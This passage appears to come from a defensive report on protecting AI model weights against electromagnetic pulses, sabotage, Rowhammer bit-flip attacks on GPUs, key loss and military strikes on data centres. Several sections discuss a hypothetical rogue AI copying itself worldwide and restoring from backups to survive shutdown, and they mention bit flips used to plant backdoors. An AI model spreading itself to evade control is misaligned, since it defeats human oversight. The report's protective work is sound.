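| E2 | A millionth of a second to one second | As E1 | As E1 | Similar to lightning |
| E3 | Seconds to several minutes | As E1 | As E1; a severe solar storm has a similar but weaker effect | Power grids and undersea cables |
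| Lightning | Under a second | Usually one site | Weather | Power and data lines |
| IEMI | Usually very short pulses, which the attacker can repeat | Usually one building or part of it | Criminals, terrorists, disgruntled employees, armed forces | Electronics near the source |

E1 is the part of the pulse most likely to damage computers directly. E2 is a smaller worry because the devices that stop E1 generally stop E2 as well. E3 changes too slowly to harm a server by itself, but it drives currents through long power lines and can bring down the grid that supplies the server. A solar storm did this in March 1989, when Quebec's grid went from normal operation to complete collapse in 92 seconds.

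A nuclear explosion near the ground also produces a pulse, but over a smaller area, where blast and fire would be at least as much of a problem.

IEMI matters to an owner because an attacker doesn't need a nuclear weapon or have to get past the guards. Radasky and Savage (2010), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference (IEMI) and Its Impact on the U.S. Power Grid*, point out that electromagnetic fields pass through fences and walls, so someone could attack unnoticed from outside.

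### How the energy gets in

An electromagnetic pulse reaches a computer through conductors and openings. Any metal cable acts as an antenna, whether it carries power, data or nothing, and a longer cable generally picks up more energy. Actual antennas are a greater risk because they are built to collect radio signals and carry them straight to a receiver. Energy can also pass through windows, vents, and the gaps around doors and panels.

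The same server can be much more vulnerable to an electromagnetic pulse in some positions than in others. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) lists the relevant factors as field strength, the length and direction of the cables, the enclosure, the device's design and whether it is switched on. He considers it highly uncertain how much overall damage even the strongest nuclear pulse would do to real infrastructure.

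Small defects in a barrier can have serious consequences. Radasky and Savage describe a 1967 accident on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, in which the ship's radar caused a parked aircraft to fire its weapons. The explosions and fire killed 134 people, and investigators traced the accident to a worn connection on the shield of one cable. Some fixes are also small, such as the mesh screen that stopped a radio transmitter beside a German motorway from interfering with early antilock brakes.

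### Upset, damage and lost data

An upset is a temporary fault, such as a frozen program or a machine that restarts. Damage means a component still doesn't work after a restart. According to electronic.se's *Standards, Methods and Issues of Destructive High-Power Microwave Testing*, a pulse that induces voltages close to a circuit's normal operating voltage may only upset it, while an electrical breakdown can let through enough current to vaporise material. Either can cause data loss, but the storage medium may also keep its contents when the electronics around it fail.

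For *Automation of the Immunity testing of COTS computers* (2014), Kasmi, Lopes-Esteves and Renard of the French government's information security agency exposed an old Pentium 4 desktop computer to pulsed radio signals while its operating system logged errors as they happened. USB devices disconnected and reconnected, the keyboard port received keystrokes that nobody had typed, and errors appeared on the wired network connection. The processor's temperature sensor gave wildly wrong readings, then returned to normal when the signal stopped.

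If a false temperature reading makes a computer appear to be overheating, the computer will shut itself down, and one stopped machine can halt a training run. If the logs show many machines reporting impossible temperatures and USB faults at the same moment, staff have reason to suspect interference rather than unrelated breakdowns.

An electromagnetic pulse that cuts the power can harm data even if it never reaches the drive. Solid-state drives hold new data in temporary memory before writing it permanently, and a power outage can interrupt this process. *Investigating Power Outage Effects on Reliability of Solid-State Drives* (2018) notes that some expensive drives have batteries or capacitors to finish writing the data, but that an outage can also cause unpredictable failures that these don't prevent.

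Model weights are most at risk while the training software is saving a checkpoint. If it saves one every six hours and a power failure ruins the newest, the owner loses about six hours of training, as long as the previous checkpoint is on a drive that survived. A finished weight file is in much less danger because nothing is writing to it.

### A pulse test of disks, cards and computers

The most useful public experiment on storage comes from the Military University of Technology in Warsaw. In *Susceptibility of IT Devices to HPM Pulse*, Przesmycki and Wnuk (2018) saved a document, a photograph, a video and a binary file on each storage device and checked that the files were readable. They then exposed the device to a pulse in a shielded chamber, took it out, and tested it with another computer. If it still worked, they repeated the process with a stronger pulse, using up to eight strengths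 and usually five exposures at each.

| Device | Number | Result, from step 1 (weakest) to step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi routers | 2 | Failed in nine of ten exposures at step 1 |
| Tablets | 4 | Three had some failures at step 1; all failed every time at step 4 |
| Notebook computers | 8 | First failures at step 2; all failed every time at step 4 |
| External hard disks | 4 | The oldest first failed at step 3, two at step 5, and the largest and newest at step 6 |
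| Computers built to TEMPEST rules | 2 | Occasional failures from step 5; failed every time at step 8 |
| USB flash drives | 5 | Occasional failures from step 6; most failed every time at step 8 |
| MMC memory cards | 2 | Failed only at step 8 |
| SD memory cards | 4 | No failures |

The devices with antennas or many connected parts failed first. The memory cards, which are tiny and had no cables attached, did best. This fits the general rule about conductors and suggests that a small unplugged device may survive a field that ruins the computer it belongs to. Ten pulses had the same effect as one, so Przesmycki and Wnuk concluded that only the strength of the pulses mattered, not their number. That may not hold for other equipment, because according to the electronic.se article, bursts of pulses can add up and eventually break a component.

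The experiment doesn't establish whether a pulse would permanently destroy weights stored on a drive. The results count "interference (damage)" as a single category, so they don't distinguish a drive that needed restarting from one that was dead. Przesmycki and Wnuk also didn't report whether a specialist could have recovered the files from a dead drive by repairing its electronics. They call their results very limited and ask for tests on more devices.

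The equipment was also very different from what a laboratory would use. The memory cards held between 16 MB and 1 GB, and the largest disk held 1 TB, half of what the example model needs at 16 bits per weight. No public pulse test of modern data-centre flash drives appears to exist. *Solid State Drive Radiation Assurance With Active Testing* (Wilcox, Wood and colleagues, 2024) tested industrial and automotive flash drives against ionising radiation, but that hazard works differently, so the results can't replace a pulse test. Neither the Warsaw nor the French experiment included an AI accelerator, so neither directly measured how a rack full of them would fare.

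It isn't clear whether newer equipment withstands electromagnetic pulses better. Przesmycki and Wnuk found that newer storage devices were much less susceptible than older ones. Radasky and Savage expected dense, fast, low-voltage electronics to be more susceptible, and a 2004 report by the IEC, the international body for electrical standards, also described older equipment as less sensitive. All three may be right about the equipment they considered, so an owner would need to test a particular model to know whether its age helps or hurts.

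### What a pulse would do to each storage medium

**Flash drives** store data as electric charge trapped in tiny cells, which hold it without power. A pulse would have to disturb that charge to erase the data, and it would probably destroy the drive's controller or connector first. Losing the controller could still mean losing the file, because the controller keeps the map of where the data is stored and, if the drive encrypts its contents, may also hold the key. A flash drive with a dead controller should count as lost unless the maker has shown that the data can be recovered.

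Flash backups can also lose data when left without power. Industry rules require a fully worn drive to keep its data for only three months without power, according to Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support page for its servers. A newer drive should last much longer, but old flash drives left in a shielded cupboard might lose the weights even without an attack, unless someone powers them up at intervals.

**Magnetic disks** are less vulnerable than they sound, even though they store data in a thin magnetic layer. The strength of E1's magnetic field equals the strength of its electric field divided by the speed of light. At the benchmark E1 strength that Vermeer cites, the magnetic field is about 0.17 millitesla, roughly three times the Earth's.

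| Field | Compared with the Earth's field |
|---|---|
| Magnetic part of E1 at the benchmark strength | About 3 times |
| Slow fields that IBM says its disk, tape and server equipment tolerates | About 40 times |
| Level up to which disk drives were largely immune in one test | About 500 times |

The second row comes from IBM's *Electromagnetic compatibility* and the third from DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication. IBM's figure is for slow fields, and a field that lasts a fraction of a microsecond may affect the drive's electronics differently. But the gap is wide enough that E1 is very unlikely to erase the magnetic layer. Deliberately erasing a disk takes a purpose-built machine called a degausser, and even then, the NSA notes that the two main types of disk need different magnetic fields.

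E3 is no more likely to erase a disk. During the Quebec storm, the magnetic field changed by about 480 nanotesla a minute, or 1 per cent of the Earth's field. A nuclear E3 pulse can be much stronger, but it would do its damage through hundreds of kilometres of power line.

A pulse could break a hard disk's circuit board, its motor or the amplifier that reads the signal. The data would still be on the platters, and a recovery laboratory could try to read them with replacement parts. This would be worth attempting for a file worth $100 million, though a careful owner wouldn't want to depend on it.

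**Tape** also stores data magnetically, but most of the electronics are in a separate drive. One current Fujifilm cartridge holds 40 TB, enough for 20 copies of the example model at 16 bits. It accepts data at 400 MB/s, so writing one 2 TB copy takes about 83 minutes. A cartridge on a shelf has no cables to pick up energy, but it contains a small memory chip with its own antenna, and a pulse might damage that chip. The owner should ask the maker whether a drive can still read the tape if the chip fails, and should protect a spare tape drive as carefully as the tape. No pulse test of tape cartridges seems to be public either.

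**Optical discs** store data as physical marks that a laser reads. The NSA points out that degaussers can't erase them, and they have no circuits to burn out. They usually have a thin metal layer, though, so only a test could rule out harm from a strong field nearby. Capacity is the bigger drawback, because the example model would fill 20 discs of 100 GB each.

**Volatile memory**, including the high-bandwidth memory beside an accelerator, loses its contents in any power cut, so a pulse can erase the weights held there without damaging the hardware. The server can then reload them from storage.

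### Whether a pulse could destroy a model

A pulse would destroy a model only if it made every stored copy unreadable, including copies that are unplugged or far away. An IEMI attack that ruined every server in one building would be a disaster for the company's business, but the model would survive if a tape in another city still held an intact copy.

Vermeer considers the problem from the attacker's side, examining whether the United States could use nuclear pulses to stop a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He finds the idea unpromising. Building materials weaken the field, and strong fields would cover only a small part of the total area affected. He estimates that exposing all of the contiguous United States to strong fields would take dozens of explosions. He also warns that the AI might restore itself from backed-up systems, and that the explosions would wreck people's own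 power and communications and risk nuclear retaliation.

An owner trying to keep a model has some of the same advantages as an AI that copies itself to any server it can reach. Current models already run across several data centres, as Vox notes in an article on Vermeer's work. But the comparison is weaker for a company that deliberately keeps three copies in guarded places. If those three are in one metropolitan area, a single nuclear explosion could expose them all.

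A nuclear pulse could also cut power to several sites at once, since even sites a thousand kilometres apart may depend on the same grid. An analysis for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which the guidelines reproduce, warned that recovery from an extreme solar storm could take months in many areas. The weights would probably survive such an outage, but the owner would have nowhere to run them. The outage could also last longer than the three months for which a worn flash drive has to keep its data without power. Storing a backup on tape or disk avoids that risk of data loss, and keeping one on another grid, perhaps on another continent, gives the owner somewhere to run the weights.

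### Protection, in order

Protection starts with distance and access control, which cost the least if the owner plans them before building. Away from its source, a radiated field loses roughly half its strength each time the distance doubles. Guards can keep unknown vehicles and equipment away from the walls, and the most important racks can go in the middle of the building. Rooms where power and data cables enter also need locks, because IEMI can travel along cables as well as through the air. Distance helps against a nuclear pulse only if copies of the weights are kept in different regions.

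**Shielding** comes next, with the same kind of conductive barrier that weakens outgoing leaks. Engineers give the reduction in decibels (dB):

Share of the field remaining = 10^(−dB/20)

| Reduction | Field remaining | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 dB | 50% | Doubling the distance from the source |
| 20 dB | 10% | A windowless building with metal siding |
| 30 dB | 3% | Minimum for Level 3 in the US guidelines |
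| 80 dB | 0.01% | Minimum for Level 4 |

The formula divides by 20 because it applies to field strength. Power is proportional to the square of the field, so 60 dB of shielding cuts a leaking signal's power to a millionth and its field to a thousandth. The decibels from separate layers roughly add up, so a 30 dB rack inside a 20 dB building might give 50 dB, leaving 0.3 per cent of the field.

**Filters and surge protectors** limit the pulse carried by cables that pass through the shield. An unfiltered power line can carry the pulse through a thick metal wall. Protectors made for lightning give some protection, but E1 rises faster than lightning, so important equipment needs protectors rated for EMP.

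**Fibre-optic links** don't carry the currents that a pulse induces in metal cables, because glass doesn't conduct electricity. The cable mustn't contain metal, which some makers add for strength or to protect against rodents. The equipment at each end still needs protection.

**Spare parts** let staff repair the damage, provided the same pulse doesn't destroy them, so they should be stored unplugged in a metal container. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (2016) argues that a mobile phone would very probably work after a pulse if it was unplugged, but would be beyond repair if it was charging at the time. This is a reasoned guess that wasn't tested, and both outcomes are probably less certain than the paper suggests. Unplugging spares is still a good idea because it disconnects them from the longest conductors.

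**Unplugged backups in a shielded cabinet** protect the weights themselves. The cabinet should also contain everything needed to read them: a compatible drive, a small computer, cables and software. The owner also needs a copy of the decryption key outside the data hall, in case the pulse damages equipment there.

**Regular testing** applies to all the other measures. A shield gets worse as door seals wear and bolts loosen. The guidelines use the term "hardness maintenance and surveillance" for the necessary work of maintaining the barrier and measuring whether it still works.

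### CISA's four levels

The National Coordinating Center for Communications defines four levels of protection against electromagnetic pulses, based on how long an organisation can tolerate an outage. Each level adds to the one below. These levels are unrelated to RAND's security levels.

| Level | Permitted outage | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer than hours | Unplug spares and wrap them in foil or put them in metal containers; fit at least lightning-rated surge protectors; keep a week of fuel and supplies |
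| 2 | Hours | EMP-rated surge protectors; high-quality uninterruptible power supplies; metal-free fibre; protected backup power |
| 3 | Minutes | Shielded racks, rooms or buildings with at least 30 dB of protection; IEC standards; 30 days of protected power |
| 4 | Seconds | At least 80 dB; US military standards; protected double-door entrances; more than 30 days of power and fuel |

The scale is based on how long an outage can be tolerated, so it suits a service better than a file. A laboratory might manage without its model for a week, which suggests Level 1, but it could never accept losing the weights permanently. It therefore makes sense to choose one level for the machines and another for the backup. Level 4 is meant for work such as nuclear command, where an interruption of a few seconds could lead to deaths. Few AI services could justify it for a whole building.

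Several standards turn these levels into requirements that a supplier can meet:

| Document | Use |
|---|---|
| IEC 61000-2-9 and 61000-2-13 | Define the nuclear pulse and other high-power fields that equipment may face |
| IEC 61000-4-23 and 61000-4-24 | Test shields against radiated fields, and filters against surges on cables |
| IEC 61000-4-25 | Tests whether whole pieces of equipment withstand a nuclear pulse |
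| IEC TS 61000-5-10 | Guides users through the other IEC documents on the subject |
| MIL-STD-188-125-1 and MIL-HDBK-423 | US military requirements and guidance for protected buildings |

The last IEC document in the table (IEC, 2017) is a sensible starting point for a civilian data centre. A contract should name the standard, the reduction in decibels, the range of frequencies and who will measure it, because "EMP-proof" on its own means almost nothing. As with shields against leaks, the buyer should ask for a measurement with all the cables and pipes in place.

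The U.S. Army has a published procedure for testing equipment that covers planning, instruments and how to record results. Sandia National Laboratories' *Friendly electromagnetic pulse improves survival for electronics* describes timing a pulse to hit a component at a critical moment in its operation. A similar test for a storage server would send the pulse while the server was writing a checkpoint of random numbers, since a server that passes when idle might fail when busy. Only a specialist laboratory should do this, on equipment that holds no real weights.

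### Shielding a hall or a cabinet

Suppose a developer has a 100-megawatt hall of accelerators that cost $3 billion, including buildings. The developer can shield the whole hall to Level 3 or buy one shielded cabinet for a backup of the weights.

The National Coordinating Center for Communications says Level 3 can cost far less than 1 per cent of a system's price at many sites, and Level 4 between 1 and 5 per cent if the owner includes it from the beginning. At a cautious 1 per cent, shielding the hall would cost $30 million. The cabinet and its contents might cost $100,000, an invented figure. The table spreads both costs over ten years. It is based on the assumptions that a pulse would ruin half the unshielded hall and that retraining the model would cost $100 million.

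| | Whole hall | One cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $3 million | $10,000 |
| Loss prevented | $1.5 billion of equipment | $100 million of training |
| Annual chance at which it pays for itself | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Lines through the shield | Every power, cooling and data line | None while the door is shut |
| After the pulse | The model may keep running | The owner needs working machines before the model can run |

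The hall's shield pays for itself if the chance of a pulse strong enough to ruin half the hall is at least 1 in 500 each year. The cabinet pays for itself at a chance of only 1 in 10,000 each year, but that is the chance of a rarer event, a pulse that leaves the owner with no other readable copy. A developer with all its copies in the hall should buy the cabinet immediately. A developer that already has a tape in another region would gain much less from the cabinet, and might do better to put it at the distant site.

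The fuel requirement makes the shielded hall harder to justify than the table suggests. Level 3 calls for 30 days of protected power, and a 100-megawatt hall would use 72 million kilowatt-hours in that time. At about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre of diesel, the owner would have to store 18 million litres, enough to fill about 500 road tankers. Without that fuel, the hall could survive a nuclear pulse and then stand idle because the grid was down. The guidelines' cost estimates were probably not written with AI data centres in mind.

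The grid would probably still be working after an attack with intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI), so shielding the whole hall would be more useful than against a pulse that also takes down the grid. Even then, the owner could start by shielding the few racks that everything else depends on, such as those holding the key service, the storage controllers and the main network switches. A developer that already plans to use shielded racks to stop electromagnetic leaks should ask the supplier to test them against pulses too, because adding the requirement later will cost more.

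### Vendors' warnings and the record of incidents

Some of the strongest warnings come from companies that sell protection. In its sales brochure *EMP Solutions for Data Centers*, the shielding manufacturer ETS-Lindgren says that the danger is real and that radio-frequency weapons are not fictitious. Emprimus' *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference* warns that an electromagnetic attack can shut down support systems, corrupt data and damage circuits. Laboratory results support part of this, since Kasmi and colleagues corrupted signals and Przesmycki and Wnuk broke equipment, but they don't show how likely an attack is or that one would erase a stored model.

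There is little public evidence of deliberate electromagnetic attacks. In 1999, the International Radio Scientific Union passed a resolution to make people aware of "the existence of criminal activities using electromagnetic tools". In 2010, Radasky and Savage knew of several unconfirmed accounts but wrote that clear, documented evidence was still hard to find. The well-documented cases they give, including the Forrestal fire, were accidents. The lack of documented attacks is only modestly reassuring, because their assessment is now 16 years old and an attack might be mistaken for an ordinary equipment fault.

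A US congressional commission described EMP, together with cyberattack and solar storms, as a "present and continuing existential threat" to critical infrastructure. It was concerned mainly with the power grid and the people who depend on it, not with data on a disconnected tape. Vermeer, whose subject is closer to this report's, stresses how little anyone knows about the effect of EMP on real data centres.

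Official advice and commercial interest also overlap. Radasky, a principal author of the 2019 guidelines, is president of Metatech, a company that specialises in electromagnetic threats, and the guidelines include an appendix of vendors. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and Radasky was frank about the lack of confirmed attacks, but the overlap is a reason to get a second opinion before paying to shield a building.

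Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* reports that many data-centre operators have left EMP out of their risk assessments. A reviewer can quickly check whether a developer has also left it out by asking where the nearest unplugged copy of the weights is, what it is stored on, and whether the machine that reads it is plugged in.

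## Preventing sabotage of the weights and restoring them

An administrator can delete a model's weights with a command, malicious code can scramble them, and a fire or missile can destroy the building that holds them. An electromagnetic pulse is one of the rarer causes of loss. The copies the owner has left after an attack depend on which ones the attacker could reach.

| Threat | Copies at risk | How the owner finds out | What usually survives |
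|---|---|---|---|
| Code that deletes or encrypts files | Every copy that an infected machine or stolen account can write to | Files vanish or won't open | Disconnected and unalterable backups |
| Insider with deletion rights | Every copy the insider administers | The same way, or when a restoration fails | Copies under other administrators |
| Silent corruption | The copy in memory, or the stored file and later backups of it | Wrong answers or a failed check | Older copies that match a known-good record |
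| Attack on a site | Everything in the building, perhaps in the region | Immediately | Copies in another region |
| Loss of encryption keys | Every copy that needs those keys | When someone next asks for the key | Copies under a different key |

### Deletion by malicious code or an insider

Ransomware encrypts its victim's files so that the attacker can sell the victim the key, while a wiper destroys the files. Both do the most harm if they also reach the backups. FAI warns that damage can spread from a cluster's management systems to the whole cluster, and recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

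An offline backup, such as a tape on a shelf, is safe from remote attack because it isn't connected to a network, but it is only as recent as the last time someone connected it. An unalterable backup stays connected, on storage that prevents files from being changed or deleted before a set date. It can receive new files at any time, but its safety still depends on the honesty of whoever controls the storage system's clock and billing account.

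A finished model suits both methods because its weights never change. The owner can write the backups on the day training ends, and no program needs permission to write to them again. Checkpoints from a run in progress are harder to protect because a new one appears every few hours. The backup system should fetch each checkpoint itself, so that the training servers need no access to the backup store. Malicious code on those servers could still supply a bad checkpoint, but it couldn't alter or delete the good ones already stored.

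If an attacker encrypts the weights and demands a ransom for the key, an owner with a sound backup can restore them without paying. The backup doesn't help if the attacker also copied the weights and threatens to publish them.

A storage system can't distinguish an insider's commands from those of malicious code using the insider's account, so the same backups protect against both. But an insider has more time, and one who runs the backups could switch them off and wait for the old ones to expire. A second administrator who can't delete anything should therefore get an alert whenever an expected backup doesn't arrive.

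The owner can also delay deletion, so that a delete command might only mark a checkpoint for removal in 14 days, with two people needed to shorten the wait. This gives the owner time to reverse malicious or mistaken deletions, including mistakes by AI agents that tidy up storage. But it also gives a thief more time to find old copies. At four checkpoints a day, a 14-day wait keeps up to 56 unwanted checkpoints (112 TB for the example model). It makes more sense to apply the delay only to the checkpoints chosen as backups and delete the rest immediately.

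### Losing the keys

Losing a 32-byte encryption key can be as damaging as losing every drive. A saboteur might delete the key, but accidents are probably more common. The device that holds the key may fail, the only person who knows a passphrase may leave, or staff who erase retired drives by destroying their keys may destroy the wrong one. Owners who change their keys regularly can also lose access to old backups, which still need the old keys. They must keep each old key for as long as its backup exists, or re-encrypt the backup with the new key.

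If the owner splits the key among custodians, the balance between the risks of loss and theft depends on how many shares it takes to rebuild it. Suppose each share has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable when the owner needs it and a 5 per cent chance of reaching a thief, independently of the others:

| Shares needed | Owner can't rebuild the key | Thief can rebuild the key |
|---|---|---|
| One undivided key | 5% | 5% |
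| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | under 0.0001% |

Requiring all five shares almost rules out theft, but it makes the owner more likely to lose the key than if it were kept whole, because losing any one share is enough. Three of five is a good default, and an owner who fears loss more than theft could choose two. As with copies of the weights, keeping the shares independent matters more than the exact numbers. Five custodians who work in one building could all be out of reach after an attack on it, and five shares in the same password manager can be stolen or lost together.

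### How little damage disables a model

Small rounding errors across a model partly cancel out, but one very large error may have nothing to cancel it. A 16-bit weight stores its size and its precise digits in separate bits, so changing one bit can make the weight 65,536 times larger or alter only its last digit.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker could cause such changes on a GPU using Rowhammer, a class of attack in which a program changes bits in memory that it has no permission to write to. The target was an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The card's error correction was turned off, and the attacker had to be running a program on the same card as the victim.

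Researchers tried four different bit changes on five image classifiers and reported the worst of 50 attempts for each. Two of the changes cut average accuracy from 71 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The accuracy of one classifier, ResNet50, fell from 80.3 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The other two changes made almost no difference.

Language models can be just as fragile. *SBFA* (2025) and *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) both report disabling them by changing a single bit. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the individual parameters that an earlier study had identified as critical. They tested two of the models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

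| Model | Change | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models | One bit | Worse than guessing on MMLU | *SBFA* |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One bit | 0% accuracy and garbled text | *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* |
| OLMo-1B | Critical parameters set to zero | ARC-Easy score fell from 60.7% to 27.0% | Subramanian and colleagues |
| OLMo-7B | Critical parameters set to zero | ARC-Easy score fell from 73.3% to 60.5% | Subramanian and colleagues |

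The change in the last row made OLMo-7B about 4,400 times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, although its effect looks mild in the table. As with degraded copies, an owner who tests only with multiple-choice questions could miss a near-total failure.

Subramanian and colleagues found no measurable effect in five other models when they chose the parameters by size alone. Those models may have no critical parameters, or size may be a poor way to find them. All the models in the table are far smaller than the example model, and it is unknown how a trillion-parameter model would respond.

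Hardware in large data centres fails so often that an owner has reason to check the weights for corruption even if nobody is attacking. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) changed about three bits in every 10,000 at random in OPT-125M, a very small language model. The model collapsed in a few trials, and the researchers traced some of those collapses to single bits that could cause one alone. They propose a way to make existing models less sensitive to such errors without retraining.

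Staff can easily spot a model that produces gibberish and reload it from a good file. Subtle changes are more worrying. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that changed bits to plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Scanning the weights for unusually large numbers won't reliably find tampering, because the change in *SBFA* kept the altered weight within the normal range for its layer.

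### Error-correcting memory and NVIDIA's response

Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores a few extra bits with each small block of data and uses them to check the block when a program reads it. The common form on workstation cards works like this:

| Wrong bits in a block | What the memory does |
|---|---|
| One | Corrects the error and carries on |
| Two | Detects the error but can't correct it, so the card stops |
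| Three or more | May "correct" the block to a wrong value without any warning |

In 2025, turning on error-correcting code (ECC) was enough to stop the GPUHammer attack. Lin and colleagues measured its effects on the A6000 and found that it reduced usable memory by about 6.5 per cent and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. Several teams published stronger attacks over the following year, some of which gave the attacker control of the whole machine, but ECC stopped those too.

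Error correction (ECC) is no longer enough to protect some NVIDIA workstation cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four models with ECC off and caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit changes per gigabyte, up to 500 times the previous record. These included 387 double errors and two triple errors, which ECC can't correct. With ECC on, an A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each one made the card unusable until a reset, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud, so the card could be out of service for about a quarter of the time. They also took control of the machine with ECC on.

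The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack in April 2026, and NVIDIA responded with advice on how to set up and run the cards. OSG (2026), in an alert to research computing sites, points to NVIDIA's Security Notice 5873 and says that the attack has no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, NVIDIA advises owners to keep ECC on, isolate the GPU's access to the rest of the machine's memory, watch the error reports and restrict untrusted programs. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November 2026 as the release date for the attack code, so owners of affected cards should follow the advice now.

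Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated the attack on an accelerator with high-bandwidth memory, the kind that most frontier models run on. Lin and colleagues saw no bit changes on the A100 they tested in 2025. They couldn't tell whether its memory resists the attack or its built-in error correction hid the changes. They expect such correction to make attacks harder but not impossible.

The attacker also has to run a program on the target GPU, so an enclave that runs only approved code is much less exposed than a research cluster or a cloud machine that several customers share. The simplest precaution is never to share a GPU that holds valuable weights. In confidential-computing mode, one virtual machine has the whole GPU to itself, which would have blocked the 2025 attack on another customer's model.

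### Hashes, signatures and the copy in memory

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, often 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The owner records the hash while the weights are known to be good. If the file still produces that hash later, it hasn't changed.

Hashing the example model's 2 TB at 1 GB/s takes 33 minutes, or under four if ten machines share the work. Recording a hash for each of the 400 shards, as well as one for the whole list, lets staff replace only the 5 GB shards that fail the check.

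An attacker who can change both the weights and the recorded hash can make altered weights pass the check. A digital signature prevents this. After each checkpoint, a signing service on a separate machine signs a list that contains the hashes, the model's name, the training step and the date. Only the service can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. The list includes the step and date because an attacker could otherwise swap in an older, genuine checkpoint.

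As with code, a signature shows only who approved the weights, not whether they were good. If a fault damages the weights in memory during training, the software will save the damaged version and the signing service will sign it. Guo and Tomlinson call for checkpointing that can work around failed hardware without compromising the run's integrity, and FAI finds that existing standards don't cover this well enough. Testing a checkpoint before signing it would catch the worst damage.

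The same gap exists after training. The hash describes the file on the drive, while the model runs from a copy in the accelerators' memory. In the 2025 GPU experiments, the weight file could have matched its hash perfectly while the classifier got almost every answer wrong. The owner needs separate checks for the copy in memory:

| Check | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the stored file | Any change since the owner recorded the hash | Earlier damage, and all changes in memory |
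| Signature | A file or hash list that the owner never approved | Bad weights that the owner approved |
| Error-correcting memory | Small faults in a block | Some larger faults, and changes by software allowed to write there |
| Repeated checksum of the loaded weights | Changes since loading | Everything, if malicious code controls the program that checks |
| Fixed questions with recorded answers | Damage that affects those answers | A backdoor, or damage to other abilities |

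Reloading the weights from a verified file at regular intervals removes damage that these checks missed and limits how long any change in memory can last.

A training run needs more, because the damage passes from each checkpoint to the next. If staff discover corruption ten days after it began, the last 40 checkpoints are useless. Keeping all 240 from a 60-day run would solve the problem but leave 480 TB of checkpoints that a thief could steal. The owner could compromise by keeping everything from the last two days, one checkpoint a day for the 12 days before that, and one a week from earlier, which is about 26 checkpoints, or 52 TB. The corruption would then cost the owner at most 11 days of training, about $18 million of a $100 million run, instead of forcing a restart from the beginning.

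### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Backups in the same building or city offer little protection against an attack on the site. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, in what Uptime Institute called the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Two sites in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits, and a drone came down near the third, in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes AWS as saying the strikes caused structural damage, power loss and water damage from putting out fires.

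AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so a region can survive losing one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline.

The Iranian strikes on AWS facilities interrupted service and left some customer data unrecoverable. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing company reported disruption, which AP described at the time as localised and limited. Six months later, on 15 September, AWS said it could not restore anything stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). In Reuters' *Amazon’s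 AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, the company says it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved.

AWS began advising customers to leave its Bahrain region after the first zone failed in March, and most had moved before the region went down in April. No report of the strikes mentions model weights among the losses.

A developer with a copy of the weights in each of Bahrain's zones would have seemed well protected but could have lost every copy. AWS keeps the zones in a region within 100 km of one another, and the damage in Bahrain exceeded what it had designed them to withstand. In the calculation about copies, the war would count as a shared cause of loss. RAND's experts gave military action a low score partly because they expected the threat of retaliation to deter it, which it evidently didn't in this case.

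The weeks between the first and second failures were more than enough time to copy 2 TB. Finding somewhere safe to send the copy would have been harder. An owner who rents the first available server during a war may save the weights from destruction but expose them to theft, so a destination with the right level of security should be ready in advance. Reuters reports that the United Arab Emirates is considering other ways to protect a planned AI site, including dispersing the buildings and putting them underground.

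### Whether states would attack AI projects on purpose

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts US military work there. The strikes are therefore good evidence that a state can destroy data centres, but not that a state would do so to stop a rival's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states would destroy data centres for that purpose. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

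The paper's argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds such a system could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Rivals lose either way, so they would threaten to sabotage the project or carry out the sabotage. The threat alone might persuade a state not to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks range from spying and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

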